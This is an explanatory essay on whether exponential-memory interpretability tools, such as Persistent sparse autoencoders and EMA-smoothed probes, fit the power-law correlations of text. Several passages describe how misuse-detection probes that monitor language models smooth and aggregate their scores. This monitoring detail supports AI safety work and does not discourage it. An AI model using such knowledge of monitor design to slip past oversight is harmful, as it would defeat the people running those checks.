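# Do exponential-memory interpretability tools misfit the long-range statistics of language?

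## What is exponential memory, and what would count as a misfit?

Exponential memory summarises a sequence as it goes by. Every past item contributes to the summary, but its contribution shrinks by the same factor each time a new item arrives. Engineers have long used such averages to smooth noisy measurements, mostly because they need little storage and computation. The summary is a single number, and updating it takes only that number and the newest item. In 2025 and 2026 researchers began building these averages into tools for interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained AI models, and applying those tools to language models.

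Text may be hard to summarise with an exponential memory, because words far apart in a document remain related, and the relation seems to weaken with distance much more slowly than the memory fades. Whether that makes the tools wrong or merely simple depends on what people use them for.

### Tokens, hidden states and features

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes them through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state or activation vector. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, this list has 2,304 numbers. The model computes each hidden state from the token and everything before it, so the hidden state at the word "bank" can carry the information that the document is about rivers.

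The individual numbers mean little to a human reader. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large dictionary. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives the usual form in two equations:

$$z = \sigma(Ax + a), \qquad \hat{x} = Bz + b$$

The first equation turns the hidden state x into a list z with one entry for each dictionary direction. Researchers choose σ so that most entries are zero. The second equation adds up the directions with nonzero entries, each scaled by its entry, to give a reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts the weights A and B and the offsets a and b to bring x̂ close to x. A feature is one dictionary direction together with how strongly it is active at each token. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) uses dictionaries of 16,384 features, of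 which about 20 are active at a typical token. One of these features responds to SQL commands that create tables.

Neither equation involves any other token, so if a document's hidden states were shuffled, an ordinary SAE would return the same features in shuffled order. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point statistically. The training objective is a sum with a separate term for each token. If that sum is read as the logarithm of a probability, it corresponds to a product of separate probabilities, so an ordinary SAE has a built-in assumption that the features at one token are independent of those at the next. That assumption is plainly false of language. The SAE's features can still persist from token to token because they inherit whatever persistence the hidden states have, but the SAE adds no memory of its own.

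### Tools that average over tokens

The simplest memory one can add is a running average. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, needed one for a probe, a small classifier that scores hidden states. Theirs looked for prompts that seek help with biological weapons. Averaging the scores over the whole prompt worked badly on long inputs, where the dangerous passage may be a tiny fraction of the text. They therefore computed an exponential moving average (EMA) along the prompt and took its highest value:

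$$\text{EMA}_t = \alpha\, s_t + (1-\alpha)\,\text{EMA}_{t-1}$$

Here s is the score at token t, and α is 0.5, the value that did best in preliminary experiments. If we write λ for 1 − α and expand the equation, the score from k tokens back has weight (1 − λ)λᵏ. With λ at 0.5, the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. These weights are the tool's memory kernel. Suppose ten consecutive tokens score 1 in a prompt of 10,000 tokens, and the rest score 0. The plain mean over the prompt is 0.001, but the exponential average reaches 0.999 by the tenth of them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) includes the same probe, with the same α, among its baselines for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks.

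The misfit question concerns tools that contain an explicit exponential average over tokens, and there are few of them so far. The EMA probe averages one score with one fixed λ. The Persistent SAE of Luo and colleagues learns a separate λ for every feature. It is the main case because a reader can take each λ as a measure of how long something lasts. The same paper also tries adding exponential averages to an ordinary SAE after training. Some other tools capture temporal structure by rewarding similar features at neighbouring tokens, or by predicting each hidden state from its context. They have no λ, so the question does not arise for them in this form.

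### How correlations fade

The signal these tools work on also has a memory, meaning that its values at different positions are related. The usual measure of this is the autocorrelation, which is how similar the signal is to itself a given number of tokens earlier, beyond what chance would produce. That number of tokens is the lag, written τ.

Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, start from plain tokens. They take the probability that two tokens τ apart are identical and subtract the probability that they would match by luck, given how common each token is. In a toy language with two equally frequent words, luck alone produces a match half the time. If words three positions apart match 60 per cent of the time, the excess at lag 3 is 0.1. For hidden states the dot product replaces the match, since it is large when two vectors point the same way. Cagnetta and Acevedo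 shift and rescale the hidden states φ so that their average is zero and their average squared length is one, and then define

$$c(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\left[\phi_{T-\tau}\cdot\phi_{T}\right]$$

which is the average dot product between the hidden state at position T and the one τ tokens before it.

Writing this as a function of τ alone assumes stationarity, meaning that the signal's statistics do not depend on the position in the text. Lubana and colleagues tested this assumption by computing the autocorrelation separately for each position and lag in two language models. It changed noticeably with position in the models, but hardly at all in an artificial stationary signal they built for comparison. A single curve for hidden states therefore depends on the choice of reference position, and Cagnetta and Acevedo use the last token.

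Autocorrelations can decay in two ways that matter here. In exponential decay, the autocorrelation falls by the same factor with every further step. Caffeine leaves the body in roughly this way. Its half-life is about five hours, so half remains after five hours, a quarter after ten and an eighth after fifteen. A quantity that falls as λ to the power τ, where τ is the number of steps, takes −1/ln λ steps to fall to about 37 per cent of its starting value. This number of steps is called the time constant, and for the EMA probe it is 1.4 tokens.

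Power-law decay is a fall by the same factor with every *doubling* of the lag, as in τ to the power −β. Aftershocks are a familiar case. Their frequency drops roughly in inverse proportion to the time since the main earthquake, so the tenth day brings about a tenth as many as the first, and the hundredth day about a hundredth. Each halving takes longer than the one before. Lin and Tegmark (2017), in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*, found rough power laws of this sort in the human genome, in a Bach partita and in English and French text, using a relative of autocorrelation called mutual information. (Zipf's law, the better-known power law of language, is a different matter. It concerns how often words occur, and has nothing to do with the distance between them.)

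Lin and Tegmark also proved that a process whose next symbol depends only on the current one cannot produce a power law, whatever its probabilities. An exponential average updates in much the same way, from its current state and the newest input, so using such a tool on text looks suspect.

### The two decays side by side

Luo and colleagues tested ordinary SAEs and found an exponent that is realistic to use here. They measured how much of the rise along a feature's direction remains in the hidden state a given number of tokens after the feature was active. The power law they fitted on natural documents has β of about 0.32, so the remaining rise shrinks by only 20 per cent each time the lag doubles.

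At lag 16, the power law equals 0.412. An exponential that matches it there has λ = 0.946, the sixteenth root of 0.412, and a time constant of 18 tokens. The last column below shows a slower exponential that matches the power law at lag 512 instead.

| Lag (tokens) | Power law, β = 0.32 | Exponential, λ = 0.946 | Exponential, λ = 0.996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
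| 16 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.78 |
| 256 | 0.17 | 0.0000007 | 0.37 |
| 512 | 0.14 | 0.0000000000005 | 0.14 |

At lag 64, the faster exponential is one-ninth of the power law's value. By lag 512, it has fallen to about 5 parts in ten trillion of its starting value, while the power law is still at 14 per cent of its own. Raising λ moves the error to shorter lags. The slower exponential, with a time constant of about 256 tokens, is more than twice the power law's value at lag 16.

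An exponential with λ = 0.946 loses 5.4 per cent of what is left at every token. A power law with exponent β = 0.32 loses a share of roughly β/τ per token, which is 2 per cent at lag 16 and 0.06 per cent at lag 512. Because the exponential's rate of loss is constant and the power law's falls, an exponential can't match the power law over a long range of lags. However, the 0.32 describes a median over many features, and a median can follow a power law even if no single feature does.

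### The tool's kernel and the signal's correlations

The table alone does not show that an exponential tool cannot handle a power-law signal. The tool's kernel is a set of weights on past inputs, while the autocorrelation is a property of the inputs, so the two need not have the same shape.

In *On the Curse of Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Li, E and colleagues (2020) define memory as the dependence of a network's output on its input. They study networks that carry a state from step to step, and they write each output as a weighted sum of past inputs, with weights given by a kernel. They contrast this kind of memory with the Hurst exponent, a traditional measure of long memory in time series, which describes dependence within the input.

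An exponential average can create short-range correlations and still preserve long-range ones. If its input is a series of coin flips, which have no correlation at any lag, its output has an autocorrelation of λ to the power τ at lag τ, all of it created by the averaging. If the input has power-law correlations instead, the output follows very nearly the same power law at lags well beyond the time constant. Averaging over about 18 tokens blurs the signal, but it does not remove the relation between two passages 500 tokens apart.

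This matters because a language model carries a lot of context forward by itself. If the hidden state at token 500 still encodes the topic introduced at token 1, a topic feature can be active at both tokens without the tool's memory. If the topic could be read perfectly from the current hidden state, the tool would do best with no memory, however slowly topics changed. Luo and colleagues suspect that slow features in their own tool retain a signal over long contexts partly through the decaying state and partly because the same features keep reactivating.

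### Three ways to misfit

A tool is a misfit only if it fails at what it is meant to do. The EMA probe loses nearly everything within ten tokens, but this is not a defect because the probe is meant to catch short bursts of dangerous text. Tools meant to find and describe long-lasting features can fail in three distinct ways.

The tool may be unable to *represent* the signal, meaning that no choice of parameters would fit it. A single feature with one λ would fail in this way if it had to follow the power law in the table from lag 1 to lag 512. A dictionary of thousands of features with different λ values might not, because a sum of many exponentials can form curves that a single exponential cannot. The test is whether an error remains at long lags even with the best possible parameters.

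Alternatively, good parameters may exist but *training* may not find them. Li and colleagues separate this problem from the first one and show how it can arise. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts each parameter according to its effect on the error. In an exponential memory, the effect of a mistake at a distant lag is multiplied by the exponential weight at that lag. With λ at 0.946 and a lag of 512, that multiplier is the tiny number in the table. Training can therefore stall, with the parameters barely changing while the error is still large. Their theorem covers idealised linear networks that have already learned the short-range part of the task and are missing only a part that depends on the distant past. A Persistent SAE differs from these networks in several ways, so the theorem makes such a failure plausible there but doesn't establish it. A second training run,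 with longer sequences or higher starting values of λ, would be better evidence if it settled on longer memories and a lower error.

The last possibility is that the tool fits well and people misread it. Someone might convert λ = 0.946 to 18 tokens and conclude that the feature's subject lasts about that long. The 18 tokens correctly describe the tool's averaging, but under the power law above, a quarter of the signal remains at lag 64. Someone could also make the opposite mistake, because a feature with λ = 0.996 that activates once keeps 37 per cent of its state 256 tokens later, even if the text changed subject in the next sentence. Neither mistake changes the reconstruction, so reconstruction scores would not reveal it. How much harm these mistakes do depends on how λ is used. Luo and colleagues mostly use it to rank features, calling the top 1 per cent slow. That ranking holds up as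 long as features with a higher λ really do last longer, even if every figure in tokens is wrong.

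## How does an exponential-memory feature model work, and what timescales does it learn?

The Persistent SAE is an ordinary SAE with a running average between its encoder and decoder. The encoder turns a hidden state into feature activations, and the decoder adds up the features' directions. Luo and colleagues rank features by λ, so anything that raises or lowers a feature's λ during training affects the ranking.

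### From hidden state to persistent state

For each token, the encoder computes one number per feature in the usual way and sets any negative ones to zero. A rule called BatchTopK then pools the numbers for all the tokens in a training batch and keeps only the largest, an average of 20 per token. A batch here has 2,040 tokens and the dictionary has 16,384 features, so BatchTopK keeps 40,800 of about 33 million numbers. A token rich in content may keep 40 features and a comma only three. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the pooling and gives about the same sparsity.

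The surviving numbers are the token-wise activations, written a. A standard SAE would decode them directly. The Persistent SAE first averages them, feature by feature:

$$h_j^{(t)} = (1-\lambda_j)\, a_j^{(t)} + \lambda_j\, h_j^{(t-1)}, \qquad \hat{x}^{(t)} = W_{\text{dec}}\,h^{(t)} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here j indexes the features, t is the position in the text, h is the persistent state, and W and b are the decoder's weights and offsets. The decoder's only input is h, so a token-wise activation can affect the reconstruction only through the state.

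The factor 1 − λ keeps slow features from growing large merely because they are slow. A steady activation of 10 brings the state to 10 for any λ, whereas the state would grow to 100 at λ = 0.9 if the factor were left out.

Training adjusts λ through an unrestricted number l, with λ = 0.999 × σ(l), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The cap of 0.999 ensures that every memory fades. At the cap, the time constant would be about 1,000 tokens, four times the length of a training sequence, so the cap can't explain why the learned memories are short.

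A feature's state depends only on that feature's own past, and its λ is the same in every document. Luo and colleagues list the lack of resets as a limitation, because when a text changes subject, the old topic fades from the state only at its usual rate. They also tested whether links between features would help. Using an ordinary SAE, they let each past activation add to the directions of eight other features as well as its own. Links to features with nearly the same direction helped reconstruction most, while links to features that tend to be active nearby gave only a small gain. Most of the useful past information therefore lies along a feature's own direction, so one coefficient per feature is a reasonable simplification.

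### The update by hand

This example compares a fast feature with λ = 0.14 and a slow feature with λ = 0.918. The first value is about the median for one of the models below, and the second comes from a cosmology feature in Gemma-2-2B. In this example, both features have a token-wise activation of 10 at tokens 1, 2 and 5 and zero at the others, and both states start at zero.

| Token | Token-wise activation | Fast state (λ = 0.14) | Slow state (λ = 0.918) |
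|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8.60 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 10 | 9.80 | 1.57 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.37 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.19 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 10 | 8.63 | 2.04 |
| 6 | 0 | 1.21 | 1.87 |

At token 2, for example, the slow state is 0.918 × 0.82 + 0.082 × 10 = 1.57. The fast state nearly copies the activations. The slow state changes little after a single activation or a gap, and by token 6 it is higher than it was after the first two activations.

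A high λ introduces reconstruction errors. If a topic starts abruptly and the slow feature stays active at 10, its state takes 27 tokens to reach 9. When the topic ends, the state is too high for just as long. Gradient descent will keep λ high only if the averaging reduces other errors by more, as it might when the encoder's activations switch on and off while the feature's real contribution to the hidden state stays steady.

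So λ measures how much a feature's past adds to what the encoder can already read from the present hidden state.

### Training and reconstruction

Luo and colleagues trained the tool on hidden states from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a small open model from EleutherAI. The text came from the Pile, a large English collection of papers, web pages, code and online discussions. Each training step used eight sequences of 256 consecutive tokens, and the run covered about 500 million tokens.

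The three baselines were a plain BatchTopK SAE; a Matryoshka SAE, which also trains part of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on its own; and a Temporal SAE, which rewards similar features at neighbouring tokens. All three had the same dictionary size as the exponential-memory model, the same 20 activations per token, and almost the same amount of training.

In the table, fraction of variance explained (FVE) is the share of variation in the hidden states that the reconstruction captures. For the auto-interpretation score, a judge model read passages where a feature was most active, wrote a short explanation, and used that explanation to predict where the feature would be active in new passages.

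| SAE | FVE, Pythia | FVE, Gemma | Auto-interpretation, Pythia | Auto-interpretation, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Matryoshka | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Temporal | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Persistent | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The scores are close, and most of the gaps are about as large as the reported uncertainties of 0.01 to 0.03. I would not read much into the Persistent SAE's lead in auto-interpretation, since its entry is the best of three scores, one for all its features, one for the slow ones and one for the fast ones.

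The judge also scored the token-wise activations rather than the states. The scores show that adding a memory did not make the features harder to explain at single tokens, but they don't show whether anyone can interpret the memory itself.

The decoder uses more features than in an ordinary SAE, because old activations linger. On average, about 476 features have a non-zero state on Pythia and 560 on Gemma, against about 20 active features for the baselines. Luo and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison keeping only the largest entries. With 20 entries, the Persistent SAE explains slightly less variance than BatchTopK, 0.921 against 0.929 on Pythia and 0.689 against 0.717 on Gemma. With 40 entries, the two are level on Pythia at 0.931, and the Persistent SAE is slightly behind on Gemma, at 0.718 against 0.729. Most of the lingering entries are tiny and contribute very little.

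The Persistent SAE reconstructs about as well as a BatchTopK SAE, even with every entry included (0.933 against 0.931 on Pythia, 0.725 against 0.729 on Gemma). The two would be the same model if every λ were zero, so the memory does not greatly improve reconstruction. The case for the memory therefore has to depend on what the slow features contain.

### The learned timescales

Most of the learned memories are very short. The table converts the reported λ values into time constants and also gives the number of tokens after which 1 per cent of an activation's contribution remains.

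| Model and feature | λ | Time constant (tokens) | Tokens until 1 per cent remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, median | 0.14 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Pythia-160M, 95th percentile | 0.45 | 1.3 | 5.8 |
| Pythia-160M, slowest listed example | 0.70 | 2.8 | 13 |
| Pythia-12B, median | 0.34 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| Pythia-12B, 95th percentile | 0.62 | 2.1 | 9.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, slowest listed example | 0.92 | 12 | 54 |

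If a feature's time constant is below one token, less than 37 per cent of its state survives a single step. Half of the features on Pythia-160M keep at most about a seventh of their state at each step. Even the cosmology feature on Gemma fades faster than the exponential with λ = 0.946 that matched the power law at lag 16. Gemma may have slower features, because Luo and colleagues picked their examples from features with good explanations.

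Training could have produced short memories by getting stuck near its starting point, since every λ began at 0.5. To test this, Luo and colleagues retrained the Pythia-160M tool from constant starting values of 0.1 and 0.9 and from two random schemes. The median λ ended between 0.134 and 0.142 each time, and the mean rose only from 0.162 with the lowest start to 0.182 with the highest. Longer training sequences also changed the values little. This is good evidence that the typical feature does best with a short memory, but weaker evidence about rare, very slow features, because a start of 0.9 corresponds to a time constant of only 9.5 tokens. A run starting at 0.99, a time constant of about 100 tokens, would be more informative.

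The median λ also understates how much the tool uses its memory. Luo and colleagues found that the previous token's state contributes about half of the state's total size on Pythia and 65 to 70 per cent on Gemma. In a steady text, a feature's average state equals its average activation, so this share is roughly the average λ weighted by each feature's activity. On Pythia, that average of about 0.5 is higher than the 95th percentile of the unweighted values, so a small number of slow features must account for a disproportionate amount of the activity.

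Finding slow features requires separate coefficients. Luo and colleagues trained versions on Pythia-160M in which groups of features, assigned arbitrarily by index number, shared one λ. With one λ for the whole dictionary, training settled at about 0.04, which is almost no memory. With ten or more groups, the median was about 0.13, and finer groups mainly raised the highest values. The 95th percentile was 0.18 with 100 groups and 0.44 with a λ for every feature. The jump in the median is a little odd, because ten arbitrary groups of 1,600 features should suit similar values of λ. Perhaps slow features gather in whichever group happens to have a higher λ, since training shapes the features and the coefficients together. In the finest versions, features with a higher λ also left longer-lasting traces in the hidden states, which supports using λ to rank features.

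Larger models tend to have slower features. Across ten models from the Pythia, Gemma and Llama families, the rank correlation between parameter count and median λ is 0.93. Luo and colleagues suggest that larger models can follow longer dependencies and devote more features to them, but they do not test this. The correlation could also arise because every SAE had 16,384 features and 20 activations per token, regardless of how wide the model's hidden states were. Twenty activations probably capture less of a wider hidden state, which would leave more for the memory to supply. The median time constant for Pythia-12B is still less than one token.

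### What the slow features hold

The slow features that Luo and colleagues list look like topics, including cosmology, ethnic conflict in Katanga and microbes in alpine soil on Gemma. The fast ones respond to local strings, such as "all of", or "In" at the start of a sentence. The latest version of the paper places five slow Pythia examples in the top 1 per cent, but three of them have λ between 0.36 and 0.39, below that model's 95th percentile. An earlier version placed all five in the top 10 per cent, which fits better.

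A probing experiment gives firmer evidence. Luo and colleagues took questions in five subjects, including abstract algebra and European history, from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. They joined equal-length segments from different subjects into one sequence, so every token had a known subject. Then they trained a linear probe to predict each token's subject from the features at that token, and tested it on unseen documents.

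The Gemma scores below are areas under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe gets a different share of the dictionary in each column.

| Features available to the probe | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent SAE, slowest first | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Persistent SAE, random order | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| BatchTopK, random order | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.79 |

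The slowest 0.5 per cent of features, as measured by λ, identify the subject as well as all 16,384 features of the ordinary SAE, though there are only 82 of them. The tool learned λ from reconstruction alone, without subject labels. Adding learned averages to a finished SAE doesn't produce the same result, which suggests that the encoder has to be trained together with the memory.

A memory of a dozen tokens can track a subject through a much longer passage if the same features keep reactivating, because the averaging fills the gaps between activations. The averaging also reduces noise. If the noise at different tokens is independent, an exponential average divides its variance by (1 + λ)/(1 − λ). For λ = 0.918 this factor is about 23, the same reduction as a plain average over 23 tokens.

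Another experiment by Luo and colleagues shows this reactivation at longer range. For each feature, they identified the eight others that most often became active within 16 tokens of it. They then followed a 256-token segment with a new document on either the same subject or a different one. A feature's eight partners were more active when the subject continued, and the difference lasted up to 256 tokens into the new document. The feature itself showed a smaller difference, and randomly chosen features showed none. At λ = 0.918, less than a billionth of an activation's contribution remains after 256 tokens. The decaying state therefore cannot explain a difference at that distance, and the new text must be activating the features again.

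The slow features' token-wise activations are rather jumpy. On a measure of the largest jump between neighbouring tokens, they score 0.21 on Pythia and 0.26 on Gemma, worse than the baselines' 0.13 to 0.15. The slow features' states score 0.05 and 0.03, so the smoothness comes from the averaging rather than from what the encoder has learned.

Luo and colleagues illustrate the same contrast with a single sequence of four sentences, on biology, physics, business ethics and government. They compared the slow features at every pair of tokens, after subtracting the average over the sequence. The states were on average 0.57 more similar within a sentence than between sentences. For the token-wise activations of the same features, the difference was 0.03 (0.17 within sentences and 0.14 between them). They conclude that averaging turns weak local signals into a representation of the topic.

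Averaging would produce much of the jump from 0.03 to 0.57 even from noise. Suppose the slow features became active at random, regardless of subject. With λ = 0.9, the states at neighbouring tokens would still have a correlation of 0.9, because they share most of their past. For four sentences of 25 tokens each, the same comparison would give a gap of nearly 0.5, with negative similarities between sentences. With λ = 0.8, the gap would be just under 0.3, and longer sentences would shrink it. Some of the 0.57 may well reflect the subjects, but we can't tell how much from one sequence without a smoothed-noise control.

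The probing result doesn't have this weakness. Smoothness alone would not help a probe tell algebra from history in unseen documents, because the features must respond to each subject consistently. This result is the best evidence so far that the exponential memory is useful, but it depends little on the memory's shape, because the features only have to average long enough to bridge the gaps between relevant words.

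### Smoothed probe scores

Other exponential averages in interpretability use a λ chosen by hand. Most smooth the output of probes that monitor a model for misuse, where even a very short memory can make a large difference. Cunningham and colleagues trained their mean probe and EMA probe the same way, changing only how they combined the scores at test time. The mean probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tried, which uses about 0.6 per cent as much compute as the monitored model. The EMA probe, with a time constant of 1.4 tokens, performed between classifiers that use 2 and 9 per cent as much.

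Researchers often choose an exponential average for convenience. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), part of a system that guards Anthropic's Claude models, trains with a plain average over a sliding window of 16 tokens. In use, an exponential average replaces the window because it stores only one number instead of the last 16 scores. The two can be close substitutes. With λ = 0.88, an exponential average has the same average lag as the window, 7.5 tokens, and reduces independent noise by the same amount. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the complete system flagged 0.05 per cent of queries.

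*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses a slower average, with λ = 0.9, to test whether probes respond to whole passages or only to a few alarming keywords. Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that takes weighted averages within ten-token windows and uses the highest one, so its memory stops after ten tokens instead of fading.

These settings reflect what works for catching harmful requests, so they don't show how long anything in language lasts. When λ is learned from ordinary text, as in the Persistent SAE, it does depend on the statistics of the text, but only to the extent that they help reconstruct the next hidden state.

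## How strong is the evidence that correlations in text follow a power law?

Distant words in a document are usually related, but only weakly, so it is hard to measure the shape of the curve as correlation decays with distance. Much of the disagreement is about whether that curve reflects the language itself, the formatting of the files or the limits of the sample.

### Mutual information

The autocorrelation of tokens counts exact matches, so it misses other kinds of dependence, such as the "u" that nearly always follows a "q". Studies of text therefore often use mutual information. For two symbols X and Y a fixed distance apart, it is

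$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{a,b}P(a,b)\,\log_2\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Here P(a,b) is the probability of finding symbol a at the first position and b at the second, and P(a)P(b) is what that probability would be if the two symbols were independent. The result is the average number of bits by which knowing one symbol reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero only if they are independent.

In the earlier two-word toy language, where 60 per cent of words match at lag 3 instead of 50, the mutual information at that lag is 0.029 bits. If the excess over 50 per cent halves, so that 55 per cent match, the mutual information falls to 0.007 bits, about a quarter as much. When dependence is weak, mutual information is roughly proportional to the square of the correlation, so its decay exponent is twice the corresponding β. Exponents from the two kinds of study can be compared only after correcting for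 this factor of two.

### Chains and trees

Lin and Tegmark proved that a Markov process, in which the next symbol depends only on the current one, never gives a power law. Suppose a text has two symbols, and each position repeats the previous symbol with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches. The correlation between neighbours is 0.8, and every further step multiplies it by 0.8 again. A larger alphabet has several such factors, the eigenvalues of the table of transition probabilities, and the slowest-fading one eventually dominates, so correlations still decay exponentially.

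Their proof also covers hidden Markov models, in which an unseen, changing state produces the visible symbols. The visible symbols cannot share more information than the hidden states behind them, so their mutual information also falls exponentially. A model in which each symbol depends on the previous 1,000 symbols could in principle match any curve up to that length, but even with a four-letter alphabet, it would need about 10⁶⁰² parameters.

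Lin and Tegmark's alternative is a hierarchical grammar. It starts with one symbol and repeatedly replaces every symbol with two new ones until it has a full text. One can picture the top symbol as the subject of a document, the next ones as its parts, and the bottom row as its words. Two words are related only through their nearest common ancestor. If each symbol matches its parent with probability 0.9, the correlation between two words is multiplied by 0.8 for every step on the path from one word up to that ancestor and down to the other.

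Words τ positions apart typically have a common ancestor about log₂ τ levels up, so the path between them has about 2 log₂ τ steps. The correlation is therefore about

$$0.8^{\,2\log_2\tau}=\tau^{\,2\log_2 0.8}\approx\tau^{-0.64}$$

which is a power law. Doubling the distance adds only two steps to the path, so it always costs the same factor. The table compares the chain with the tree, measuring distances back from the last word.

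| Distance | Correlation in the chain | Steps through the tree | Correlation in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 2 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 6 | 0.26 |
| 16 | 0.03 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 64 | 0.0000006 | 14 | 0.04 |
| 256 | about 10⁻²⁵ | 18 | 0.02 |

Lin and Tegmark simulated a tree with these probabilities, and the result agreed with their calculation. They found the rough power laws for English and French in the characters of 100 megabytes of Wikipedia, 27 megabytes of articles from the magazine Slate and a large French collection. On logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line, and the curves for these texts are nearly straight. The curve for a Markov process bends sharply downwards. They concluded that text behaves more like the tree than like a Markov process.

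### Markup, poems and small samples

Lin and Tegmark noticed that most of the long-range information in their Wikipedia sample seemed to come from markup resembling HTML, and most of it in their French sample from poems. Markup consists of nested elements, so a grammar should describe it well whether or not it describes prose.

Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2017), in *Do Neural Nets Learn Statistical Laws behind Natural Language?*, repeated the measurement and reproduced the power law on the same Wikipedia files, but not on the complete works of Shakespeare or on articles from the Wall Street Journal. In both, the mutual information fell quickly, much as in a Markov process, and leveled off after about ten characters. They found that the French collection contained many repeated passages, strings of numbers and stray formatting characters. After they cleaned it, the curve fell exponentially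 for the first ten characters and slowly after that, but they thought the files were too disorderly to support a conclusion.

Distant characters could still be related despite the plateau. Even when symbols are independent, a finite sample will by chance contain some pairs slightly too often and others slightly too rarely, and the formula counts these deviations as information. As a rule of thumb, the resulting error is the square of the alphabet size divided by the number of sampled pairs. Shakespeare's works, reduced to 26 letters and a space, contain 4.1 million characters, so the error is about 0.0002 bits. In the toy language, an error of this size would hide any relation that raised the share of matches from 50 per cent to less than 50.8 per cent.

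The problem gets much worse with a larger alphabet. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 100 million different pairs, a hundred times the number of words in a million-word text. Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii found that the curve for words reached its plateau after two or three points. Lin and Tegmark used an estimator that reduces this bias, but no estimator can recover a signal much smaller than the random error.

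So the objection removes much of Lin and Tegmark's evidence but doesn't show that their conclusion is false. Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii themselves say that long-range correlation exists in natural language and that mutual information between characters is often a poor way to measure it.

### Rare words in long books

Their preferred method was to mark the rarest sixteenth of the words in a text, list the gaps between consecutive marked words, and compute the autocorrelation of the gaps. In Shakespeare, the autocorrelation followed a slow power law up to a lag of about 1,000 gaps, or roughly 16,000 words if the marked words make up a sixteenth of the running text. In the Wall Street Journal, the decay was faster and lasted only to about 100 gaps, perhaps because a newspaper consists of many short articles on unrelated subjects.

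Rare words are often names or words tied to a topic, and these tend to occur in clusters. A chapter about whaling uses "whale" many times, and the word may then be absent for fifty pages. This clustering, called burstiness, can create long-range correlations in two ways. The gaps between a word's occurrences may be so unequal that a few enormous ones separate dense clusters, or they may be ordered so that short gaps follow short gaps for a long stretch. Shuffling the gaps destroys their order but keeps their lengths. Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii's autocorrelation is sensitive to the order.

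*On the Origin of Long-Range Correlations in Texts* (Altmann, Cristadoro and Degli Esposti, 2012) tried to separate burstiness from other long-range correlation. According to *Autocorrelations Decay in Texts and Applicability Limits of Language Models* (Mikhaylovskiy and Churilov, 2023), the 2012 study turned English versions of ten novels into yes-or-no series, using 41 different criteria, and found power-law correlations after separating the two effects. An SAE feature that is active at some tokens and inactive at others is the same kind of series, so a topic feature can have slowly decaying correlations simply because its activations come in bursts.

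Mikhaylovskiy and Churilov avoided the problem of rare pairs by replacing each word with a vector from GloVe, a published table in which words with similar uses have similar vectors. After subtracting the text's average vector, they measured the similarity of words up to 40,000 words apart. They used seven long works, including *Don Quixote*, *War and Peace* and Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason*, in up to five languages.

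A power law usually fitted better than an exponential. For *War and Peace* in Russian, the average error was 8 per cent with a power law and 28 per cent with an exponential. For the Spanish *Iliad*, the errors were nearly equal, at 16 and 17 per cent. Neither curve fitted the French *Iliad*, where one value close to zero inflated the percentages. An exponential or a logarithm sometimes fitted slightly better over short ranges of lags, but the power law fitted best over the longest ranges.

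This is the best evidence for slow decay over very long distances, and the texts contain no markup. But it comes from a few famous books, most of them in translation, and a book that stays with the same characters for 200,000 words is unlike most of the web pages and code that language models train on.

### A billion pairs of characters

*Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2026) measured mutual information between characters with far more data, taken from English Wikipedia and C4, a large collection of cleaned web pages. With 93 different characters and about a billion pairs, the rule of thumb gives an error of roughly 0.00001 bits, about a twentieth of the error for Shakespeare.

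Their curves explain the earlier disagreement. Mutual information first falls steeply over about 5 to 10 characters, which is the fall that Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii saw. A small amount then remains over thousands of characters, and it is easy to miss in a sample of a few million characters. On C4, this remainder follows a power law with an exponent of about 0.12 over at least a hundredfold range of distances. On Wikipedia, it is smaller and shows signs of dropping more abruptly beyond about 1,000 characters.

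An exponent of 0.12 makes the curve nearly flat, since the mutual information falls only to 58 per cent of its value when the distance grows a hundredfold. Differences between documents could account for some of this. If one page is a price list and another a sermon, two characters from the same page are related however far apart they are, because both reflect that page's mix of digits, capitals and lower-case letters. Similarly, in Lin and Tegmark's mathematics, a process that consists of several disconnected ones has mutual information that settles at a constant instead of falling to zero. Such a constant plus a declining part could resemble a shallow power law over a hundredfold range of distances.

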